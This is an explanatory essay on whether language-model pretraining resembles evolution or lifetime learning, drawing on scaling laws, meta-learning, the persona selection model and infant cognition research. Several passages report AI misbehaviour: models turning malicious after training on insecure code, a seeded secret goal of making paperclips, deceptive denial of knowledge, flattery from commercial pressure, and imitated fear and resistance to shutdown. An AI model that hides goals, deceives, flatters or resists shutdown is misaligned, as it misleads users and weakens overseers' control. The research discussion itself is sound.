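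This does count against the idea that a base model is like a newborn human, ready to learn quickly. It also fits poorly with the lifetime view, because a base model isn't much like an educated adult either. Patel and Byrnes can reply that a human life and a training run are the same kind of process, but the brain has a better learning algorithm.

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, published shortly before Patel's essay, Knoche (2026) argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects, roads and people behave. Knoche describes the lessons as fine-tuning after a long pretraining run. He also notes that a language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, so learning a new skill doesn't always take many examples. Knoche gives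 evolution some of the credit for human priors, but his driving example fits the lifetime view fairly well, since the pretraining in it happens after birth.

Children also take in much more than words. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of data by the age of 12, compared with 80 terabytes for a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. Patel also includes the senses but puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Knoche counts about 4 bits of information per token of text, so his 300 terabytes would equal about 600 trillion tokens from sight alone. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye should count.

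Blind people provide a better test than either estimate. In a comment on Knoche's post, Byrnes recalled, without checking, that more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain is visual. Yet people who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. So the volume of visual data can't explain why humans learn so much from so few words. Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people, who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words. But he doesn't estimate how many, and a child of signing parents takes in plenty of language by sight. We can't tell from this evidence whether humans' advantage comes from evolved knowledge or a better way of learning.

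### Whether a bigger model would close it

Knoche's other explanation is size. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Patel uses a well-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their "Chinchilla" paper of 2022, to argue that size can't be enough. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ weights after training on $D$ tokens:

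$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Computing cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, and a developer who spends a fixed budget as well as possible ends up with

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

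Now suppose the developer could have infinitely many weights. The second term would vanish, and the data penalty could grow by the same amount without raising the loss. The data needed would shrink by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the fitted values, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by much less than the factor of thousands or more that separates models from people. Patel concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether."

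The calculation is sound, but it applies to training in which nearly every token is new. Developers have had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) relays a finding that a model can train on the same text up to four times and do almost as well as it would with fresh text. Training many models and combining their predictions helps further, as does regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) argues that most work on scarce data hasn't made full use of the extra computation available. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, varied collections, on the theory that brains do something similar. However, four passes reduce the text needed by at most a factor of four, so repetition alone doesn't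 answer Patel.

Knoche's best evidence that networks can learn from little experience comes from games. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of a game and plans inside it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. It had no evolved knowledge or earlier experience to draw on. But on Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored about 100, compared with the human's 70,000. Byrnes argues that such results undercount experience, because a system that plays a few real games and millions of imagined ones has still needed millions of games. He adds that people usually stop attending to the world while they replay a memory.

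### A game without familiar cues

Human players have usually seen ladders before. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Then they redrew the game in several ways without changing the layout or the route to the goal. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without being told the aim.

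| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Meanings reversed, with spikes drawn as ice cream and ladders as fire | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with every ladder and platform looking different | 7.6 minutes |
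| All the object cues masked together | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version, people died about 40 times on average, wandered almost at random, and gave up so often that the experimenters raised the payment from \$1 to \$2.25 to keep them playing.

To check whether drawings that confuse people are simply harder for any learner to process, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on similar changes to a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Masking the objects, their meanings or their uses made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional architecture, which builds in an expectation that the same pattern means the same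 thing wherever it appears. People finished an early version of the small game in about 3,000 key presses, compared with about 4 million for the agent.

Much of people's speed in this game therefore comes from priors they already have, so a comparison with a network that starts from random weights exaggerates the superiority of the human learning algorithm. But the experiment doesn't separate evolved priors from learned ones. The players were adults who must have learned that keys open doors, while an interest in objects that stand out from the background could easily be innate. Dubey and colleagues note that the most useful priors in the game are also the ones that infants show earliest, with some notion of objects by two months. That doesn't prove these priors are innate, since by Byrnes's count a three-month-old has already had 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

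Prior knowledge can also make people perform worse. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the designers had hidden rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Text as upbringing

If pretraining is lifetime learning, the text is a model's upbringing, and only the code and the objectives are innate. The model then has very little innate character. The pretraining objective rewards it in the same way for predicting an honest shopkeeper's next words as for predicting a swindler's, so any leaning towards honesty would have to come from the text or from later training.

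Children have likes and dislikes from the start, and these affect what they pay attention to and learn. Patel credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the idea that loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone suggests that evolution built many specialised loss functions, which train different parts of the cortex. By contrast, a language model usually gets its first reward for good conduct in post-training, after training on trillions of tokens, so that reward can't affect what it learned from them.

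A developer who accepted this view might therefore try to put better objectives in the code from the beginning. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have an explicit reward function, and in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he treats its design as critical to safety. But he thinks a programmer can't easily write a reward for honesty, because the system has no concept of honesty until it learns one, and that concept is then stored somewhere in a huge mass of learned connections that nobody knows how to read.

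The other option is to improve the upbringing. On this view, there is no sharp line between pretraining and later training. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making good data, on which the model then trains much as it trained on internet text. A developer could therefore add honest examples at any stage. But the comparison with upbringing doesn't show which stage would have the most lasting effect, since people keep some childhood habits and drop others soon after leaving home. It also isn't obvious what a good upbringing would contain. A model that had never read a scam might be less inclined to write one, but it might also fail to recognise one.

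## The view that pretraining is something between the two, or neither

A base model knows many facts, which is odd if pretraining is like evolution, but it also needs a great deal of text, which is odd if pretraining is like a lifetime of learning. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Other researchers emphasize that pretraining imitates people, which makes it unlike either process.

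### Amodei's spectrum

Amodei orders the ways humans adapt from slowest to fastest: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. A tennis player, for example, inherits quick eyes, spends years learning the strokes, works out a new opponent's serve during a match, and reacts to each ball in a fraction of a second. Amodei suggests that a language model's stages fall between these human ones, with pretraining and reinforcement learning both between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

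He places pretraining towards the evolutionary end because a model starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Training therefore has to supply some of what people inherit. He says he can't fully explain why models need so much more data than people, though he guesses it won't matter.

Patel gave Karpathy some figures that help explain where in-context learning falls. One Llama 3 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. When it processes a prompt, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. A model can therefore repeat a prompt accurately, as we can repeat a sentence we have just heard. But Amodei mentions prompts of a million tokens, the length of several novels and far more than anyone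 holds in short-term memory.

### Loops inside loops

The spectrum is loose, and Amodei gives no way to measure where a stage falls on it. Research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, offers a more exact account. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes three nested scales of learning. Evolution captures structure that rarely changes, such as how objects move. During its life, an animal learns the general structure of a family of tasks, such as finding its way around a city. Within a single task, it adapts quickly, as a person does when looking for a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each scale supplies priors that speed up learning at the next.

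An outer loop can run within a single lifetime. In an early experiment that Wang describes, monkeys chose between two objects, only one of which brought a reward, and the experimenters introduced a new pair every six trials. The best strategy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. The monkeys needed many pairs to learn this, but afterwards one trial with a new pair was enough. The slow learning across pairs was an outer loop, and it took place within each monkey's life. So Karpathy's observation that pretraining builds circuits for in-context learning doesn't by itself show that pretraining is like evolution.

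Miconi sorts meta-learning methods by where the fast learner stores what it learns. When it uses the network's activity, which soon fades, he compares the outer loop to the changes in a brain's connections over a lifetime; when it uses the connections, he compares the outer loop to evolution. A language model does both, adapting to a prompt through its activity and to post-training through its weights. Miconi writes that "one level's innateness is another level's learning," and by this scheme pretraining counts as lifetime learning in relation to the prompt and as evolution in relation to post-training.

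The comparison with evolution is the weaker of these two. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes an algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, that looks for good starting weights $\theta$ for a range of tasks. It minimises

$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on task $t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The expression in brackets is the weights after one step of learning, so the outer loop scores a starting point by how well it does once it has learned. Natural selection does something similar when it acts on animals that have already done some learning. The pretraining loss scores the weights as they are, and nothing in it rewards a base model for responding well to post-training. Developers can add that pressure themselves if they compare pretraining recipes by the assistants that come out at the end.

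Miconi also tried removing loops from his simulated animals. When he fixed their connections for life, they failed to learn even an easier test task, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. When he removed evolution and gave a network one long life of 1,000 tasks in a row, it did no better than chance on his hardest test task. This suggests one loop can't simply replace another. However, evolution had drawn on 500,000 short lives (500 networks in each of 1,000 generations), and the long-lived network had only a crude learning rule. Gradient descent is much more powerful than that rule, so pretraining may be able to do the work of two loops at once.

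### Why laboratories build so many training environments

Patel saw a problem with Amodei's account. AI companies pay for large numbers of training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises using a particular tool, such as the messaging program Slack, and earns rewards. If pretraining's wastefulness is acceptable because it produces an efficient in-context learner, that learner should be able to pick up Slack on the job, as a new employee does, and the environments would seem unnecessary.

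Amodei replied that the aim is to generalise, not to cover every skill. He said that GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of text, which he remembers as largely fan fiction, and that getting better at such text helped little with other kinds. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which trained on text from all over the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is now going the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

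This answer is reasonable if the environments belong to the outer loop, since the monkeys also needed many pairs of objects before they could learn from one trial. But it implies that pretraining alone doesn't produce the efficient learner, and that a model with enough varied practice should handle an unfamiliar program about as well as a familiar one. If developers still had to build a new environment for every new product, Patel's doubt would be justified.

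### Ghosts

Evolution and years of learning both shaped the people who wrote the text on the internet. A jealous letter may combine an inherited emotion with spelling the writer learned at school, and a model that learns to predict the letter picks up both at once. If the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is right that people learn some ways of thinking from others in their culture, the model may acquire those too. It then matters less whether pretraining resembles evolution or lifetime learning, because the text already contains the results of both.

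This is the idea behind Karpathy's "ghosts", which he describes as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" (quoted in lnebres's blog post *speaking with ghosts*). It doesn't contradict his calling pretraining "crappy evolution", because that phrase describes what pretraining does for later training, while "ghost" describes what pretraining produces.

Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, compares the pressures that shape animals and models. Natural selection gave animals a drive to preserve themselves, emotions such as fear and disgust, and an appetite for status. A model gets most of its training signal from imitating text. Reinforcement learning then adds a tendency to work out what earns reward, and companies' tests on their users favour models that people enjoy, which he thinks encourages flattery. He calls these two later pressures "commercial evolution". He also thinks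 that models are more uneven than animals because their abilities depend on the particular data and tasks in their training. Failing at one task can kill an animal, but a model faces no such consequence for miscounting the letters in a word.

### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea, which it credits to earlier writers, into a theory of AI assistants. To predict a novel or an argument on a forum, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas, including real people and film robots. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. When a user asks a question, the model generates the Assistant's reply, and Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits largely explain how the system behaves.

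The theory predicts that a training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that question. This helps make sense of some strange results. Researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Others trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to talk about harming people. The insecure code had no such effect when the user's message asked for insecure code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

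In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that the theory would have fit equally well if the model had stayed friendly after training on insecure code, because most people who write such code are careless, not malicious. A co-author replied that the training examples look worse than careless, since about a sixth of them give every user of the machine access to a file when nobody asked for that. The commenter answered that careless programmers do this all the time, but admitted that the bird result is harder to explain away.

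A made-up example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that one programmer in a hundred is malicious, and that malicious programmers are ten times as likely as careless ones to leave a given security hole. One insecure answer then raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 9%. If each further answer counts as separate evidence about the same character, a second raises it to 50% and a third to 91%, so the rarity of malice would not protect the Assistant for long. But if careless programmers leave such holes just as often, no number of examples would make malice more likely. The commenter suggests that supporters should register predictions in advance, and I think both sides should.

 

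Assistants' behaviour also shows traces of the characters in their pretraining text. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and while running a small shop it told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, the stock example from stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the test shows where the model found its material but not what it would do unprompted.

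### Looking for the characters inside the model

In GPT-4o's internal activity, researchers found a pattern that strongly controls the misbehaviour learned from narrow training. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Another pattern, which separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters, already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

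Later work suggests the same thing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took patterns for particular traits from early in pretraining and added them to the activity of the finished assistant, which then showed more of those traits. The paper concludes that post-training "only tunes" a persona's volume, or how strongly the model shows it, though that is what a developer cares about for a trait such as deceit. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content equally well in the activity of base models and post-trained ones, although post-training had rearranged how the models represented it.

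Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may make their theory look better supported than it is, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. They cite one analysis in which fewer than 1% of the patterns were specific to the post-trained model, but these often concerned refusals and questions about the model's emotions. A small share of new patterns could therefore matter a lot for safety.

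*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether developers can put a desired character into the training text from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model with the added text scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a character and post-training brings it out. It also means that testing only the base model can miss what pretraining contributed.

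### How much the characters explain

Anthropic is unsure how complete the theory is. One extreme view is that the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction. The opposite extreme is that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

Marks and colleagues describe a test that counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. Heads would mean a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails would mean planning to poison a city's water, which it doesn't. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user, not as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many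 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Text prediction alone gives no reason to favour heads, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The Assistant's preferences may now affect everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The test doesn't show which.

A model could deceive users even when the character it is playing is honest. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, but the user would still be misled about what the model can recall. A developer who checked only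 whether each character was honest would miss the problem.

The theory has some trouble explaining mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare these to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so has a clever character get it wrong. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if every inhuman act can be explained as a poor portrayal of a character, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

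Anthropic also doubts whether the theory will hold under heavier post-training. Networks that start from random weights can learn chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require characters from text. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the characters where it can, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They add that the theory didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is only an impression. A LessWrong commenter expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually, until it might differ from any character in the text as much as a bat's wing differs from the limb it evolved from.

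### Fear without a fear circuit

An animal's fear begins in evolved circuits, such as the one that makes a mouse run from a bird. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro deny that language models have survival instincts, and a model has no brainstem. But if pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, the model could act as though it feared being shut down without having any such circuit. People have written a great deal about the fear of death, and machines in films, such as HAL 9000, fight to stay switched on. A plea for mercy is therefore a likely response when a user tells an assistant that it is about to be shut down.

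A developer who found such behaviour would then look for its source in the text, even if no reward had favoured survival. Marks and colleagues note that few characters in fiction are comfortable with being turned off, which leaves post-training few suitable ones to select from. They suggest writing stories about AIs with this trait and adding those stories to the training data. Merely training an assistant to deny that it fears being turned off could backfire, because the model might learn to play a character who hides that fear.

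Fear that a model learns from text should vary with the role it plays. A base model would show fear when writing as a condemned prisoner but might not when writing as a contented monk, whereas an animal's evolved fear circuit would operate in every situation. Post-training could make the learned fear more stable by settling on a fearful character. A system might also resist shutdown without fear, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Stories about calm robots would probably reduce this kind of resistance less than they would reduce fear.

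### Where dispositions would be set

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning generalises in the same way as pretraining, so on his spectrum a late stage with varied tasks could shape a disposition as deeply as an early one. Wang's nested loops suggest a rough order in which whatever holds across nearly all text, such as grammar, settles early, while anything that varies between kinds of text stays changeable for longer. Honesty differs a great deal between a laboratory notebook and a swindler's pitch, so on this account a developer should expect to do much of the work on honesty after pretraining.

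According to the persona selection model, pretraining determines which characters are available and which traits tend to go together, and post-training determines which character users meet. A developer could therefore fail because the pretraining text contained no suitable character, or because the post-training examples implied the wrong one. Amodei seems to accept this view too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Lockwood excerpts, he writes that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects among them instead of creating a new goal.

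Researchers could test the theory by training a model to have a trait that rarely appears in human writing, such as being at ease with the existence of many copies of itself. If post-training can instil that trait as quickly and firmly as courtesy, the range of characters in the pretraining text matters less than Marks and colleagues suppose. If the trait takes much more training, or disappears under pressure, developers would have good reason to include characters who have it in the pretraining text.

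## What human infants bring to learning

All three views of pretraining depend partly on assumptions about how much a newborn's brain can already do. Psychologists can test some of these assumptions by watching what babies look at and reach for, ideally before they have had a chance to learn.

### Faces and voices

In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes. *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* reported that the babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow scrambled faces or a blank. None of the babies had seen a real face before the test. Most psychologists ignored the result, partly because one-month-olds in other experiments showed no preference for faces, and it was hard to explain why an ability would be present at birth but missing a month later.

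Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the test with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, 1991). *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes the procedure. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she moved a head-shaped card slowly to one side. She had shuffled the cards, which looked identical from behind, so she didn't know which one the baby was seeing. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. Most of the increase over the blank therefore came from the presence of features, and arranging them as a face added only 8 degrees.

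The researchers also timed how long older babies looked at a drawing on a screen before turning away. Fourteen five-week-olds showed no preference. Fifteen ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. But at 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face less than at any of the jumbled drawings. Johnson and colleagues also put babies in a slowly rotating chair, so that they had to turn their heads to keep a drawing in view. The tendency to follow faces faded during the second month, just as the preference for looking at them was emerging, which is hard to explain with a single mechanism.

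Morton and Johnson propose two mechanisms, Conspec and Conlern. Conspec holds crude information about how a face is arranged and makes a newborn turn towards anything that matches. Conlern learns what human faces look like from the examples that Conspec has brought into view, and at about two months it starts to affect where babies look. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* places Conspec below the cortex and Conlern in the cortex, which is close to Byrnes's division between evolved circuits and a cortex that learns from scratch. Morton and Johnson use "innate" to mean that a result needs only the surroundings that all members of the species normally have, not that genes alone determine it.

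The inherited bias may be even less specific than a preference for faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a rival theory that newborns prefer any top-heavy pattern, meaning one with more in its upper half, such as two eyes above a mouth. This may be because the part of the retina that covers the upper visual field is more sensitive. One experiment found the preference for top-heavy patterns whether or not they looked like faces. By three months, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, babies have lost interest in top-heavy shapes but still prefer faces. Even a general bias toward top-heavy patterns would give newborns plenty of practice with faces, because faces are probably the most common such pattern they see up close. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face show a similar preference, as *Face detection mechanisms* notes. Human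 newborns also prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, which they must have learned.

Voices also attract babies. Adults in most cultures talk to babies in a high-pitched, melodic way, and ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, tested whether babies prefer it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that babies across 67 laboratories preferred it overall, although a handful of laboratories found the opposite. The recordings were in North American English, and babies growing up with that kind of English showed a stronger preference, so experience had apparently already adjusted the bias by the time of the test.

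### Objects and numbers

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a bolder claim than Morton and Johnson. She argues that babies have "core knowledge", a small set of inborn systems for reasoning about things like objects, numbers and other people. In her account, babies expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path and not to pass through other objects.

Much of the evidence comes from looking times. In a 1985 experiment, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. Sometimes the screen stopped at the box, and sometimes it swung all the way, through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible swing, even though they had already grown bored with that movement.

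In Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment on number, five-month-olds watched a second doll go behind a screen that already hid one. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two. In 2000, Xu and Spelke found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, which suggests a rough sense of quantity rather than counting.

It isn't clear that these babies knew anything was wrong. McMillan and colleagues note that a longer look might reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that researchers can rarely tell these apart in experiments. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer argued in 1999 that babies may watch the full swing longer just because it has more movement in it. Babies also sometimes prefer what is familiar and sometimes what is new, so researchers can interpret a result in either direction. ManyBabies has a separate project to find out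 when babies switch. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which newborns looked longer at possible hand movements than at impossible ones, the reverse of the drawbridge result. Similarly, the 19-week-olds' results don't show that they had forgotten what a face was.

Even if the five-month-olds were surprised, they may have learned what to expect from five months of watching things bump into each other. Spelke may well be right about what babies of that age expect, but the looking times don't show that the expectation is inborn.

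### Helpers and hinderers

A preference for kind characters would come closer to a moral disposition. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper then pushed the climber up, and a hinderer pushed it down. After the babies had watched this repeatedly, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, babies preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The researchers took these results as support for the view that judging others by their conduct is a biological adaptation.

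*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* objected that the two scenes also differed in conspicuous ways unrelated to helping. The climber bounced, for example, and babies might like whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the climber's gaze drove the preference.

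Other researchers then had trouble reproducing the effect. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest attempt was ManyBabies 4, in which Hamlin also took part. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the babies who saw the version with a climber, 49.34% preferred the helper.

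Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If babies chose at random, at least 26 out of 28 would pick the helper in fewer than two of every million experiments. In ManyBabies 4, if about half of the 567 babies saw the version with a climber, the standard error is only about 3 percentage points, so the true rate for those displays can't be close to the original 93%. The studies must have differed in their displays, their procedure or their choice of which babies to count.

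In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), Michael Frank, a member of the consortium, considers two explanations the most likely. The original finding may have been a false positive, perhaps because of a flaw in the displays that favoured the helper. Or babies may really prefer helpers, but the new displays didn't bring this out. All 37 laboratories showed the same standardised videos, so the project tested many babies but only one set of displays. Some people thought the videos were too fast. Frank notes that differences in procedure have mattered more than differences in population in other projects of this kind. McMillan and colleagues add that the COVID-19 pandemic may have had some effect. The second explanation is still a problem for people who believe in the effect, since it means that many experts together couldn't design a version that reliably works.

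Hamlin still finds the preference in some settings. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), Woo, Tsang and Hamlin tested 141 eleven-month-olds by video call, showing them puppet shows in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. The babies looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. The results were mixed when a puppet acted out of character once after four consistent acts, and the preference disappeared when the inconsistent act came first. Woo and colleagues note that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, still finds an overall preference for helpers. But such an average can be too high if researchers are slower to publish experiments that found no preference.

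Geraci and colleagues, who include Hamlin, looked for the preference in newborns, mostly about five days old. They showed them two looping films side by side, each with two plain grey balls. In one pair of films, one ball either approached the other or backed away from it. In the other pair, one ball struggled to climb a slope and the other pushed it up or down. Control films showed the same pushes and approaches, but the second ball never moved by itself, so it didn't look like an agent that could be helped.

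| Films | Average looking time when both balls moved by themselves | Average looking time when one ball was inert |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 and 25.1 seconds; 14 of 18 babies looked longer at approach | 30.6 and 30.8 seconds; 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 and 30.1 seconds; 14 of 18 looked longer at helping | 31.6 and 37.5 seconds; 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 and 28.2 seconds; 14 of 18 looked longer at helping | Not repeated |

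Five-day-olds can hardly have learned from experience that one ball should help another up a slope, so this is the best evidence so far that the preference is inborn. But the evidence comes from small groups of babies at a single Italian hospital. The team registered its plan for the replication in advance but couldn't repeat the control films because the lead researcher moved to another university. In the first helping experiment, the difference also came almost entirely from the first minute of viewing. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies may have been responding to balls that moved in step, without any sense of right and wrong. The visual system may pick out such patterns, as it seems to do with faces.

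Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, go further and suggest that babies may have a core concept of justice, which includes impartiality and a sense of obligation. Experience also seems to matter. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* cites a study in which 12- to 15-month-olds with siblings expected fair sharing more strongly than those without.

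None of these experiments measures how the baby itself treats others. Someone who prefers helpful people isn't necessarily helpful. Even a swindler, for example, would rather deal with honest partners. A disposition also has to be stable, but McMillan and colleagues warn that many infant tests are unreliable for individuals. A test can therefore show that a group prefers helpers but reveal little about whether a particular baby would still prefer them a week later.

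### Early care in Bucharest

A trait can depend on experience and still be hard to change later, if the experience has to come during a sensitive period early in life. For example, a baby born with a dense cataract may never see well through that eye if the cataract is removed late, while an adult who develops a similar cataract usually sees well again after surgery. Evolution has set when the visual system learns to see, but that learning still requires images from the eye. Researchers call the period critical when later experience can't make up for what was missed.

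The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied what happens when babies miss ordinary care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers, starting in 2001, recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months. They drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a trained foster family and who would stay in the institutions' usual care. Without the draw, healthier or more appealing children might have got the foster places. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

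The researchers were especially interested in attachment, a young child's bond with a particular carer. A securely attached child goes to that person for comfort when upset and then returns to playing. Smyke and colleagues reported in 2010 that about half of the foster group were securely attached at three and a half years, compared with fewer than a fifth of the usual-care group and about two-thirds of the children raised by their own families. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review, reports that secure attachment was more common among children who moved before 24 months than among those who moved later.

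This looks like a sensitive period that closes at around two, but the draw decided only whether a child moved, not at what age. A child who moved at 28 months had also spent much longer in an institution than one who moved at 10 months, so the length of the deprivation could explain the difference just as well as its timing. To separate the two, we would have to compare children who had missed care only in their first year with children who had missed it only in their third. The project couldn't make that comparison because the children in Bucharest had lived in institutions from early infancy. The review also describes a study of children who joined their carers between 6.5 and 19 months, in which the type of attachment didn't depend on age at placement. That fits a boundary near two years, though a narrow range of ages also makes any effect harder to detect.

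Some effects of early neglect faded sooner than others. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, withdrawn behaviour decreased when care improved, while indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers decreased more slowly. Several other studies found that this friendliness persisted after placement, although a more recent study found that both kinds of symptom tended to decline.

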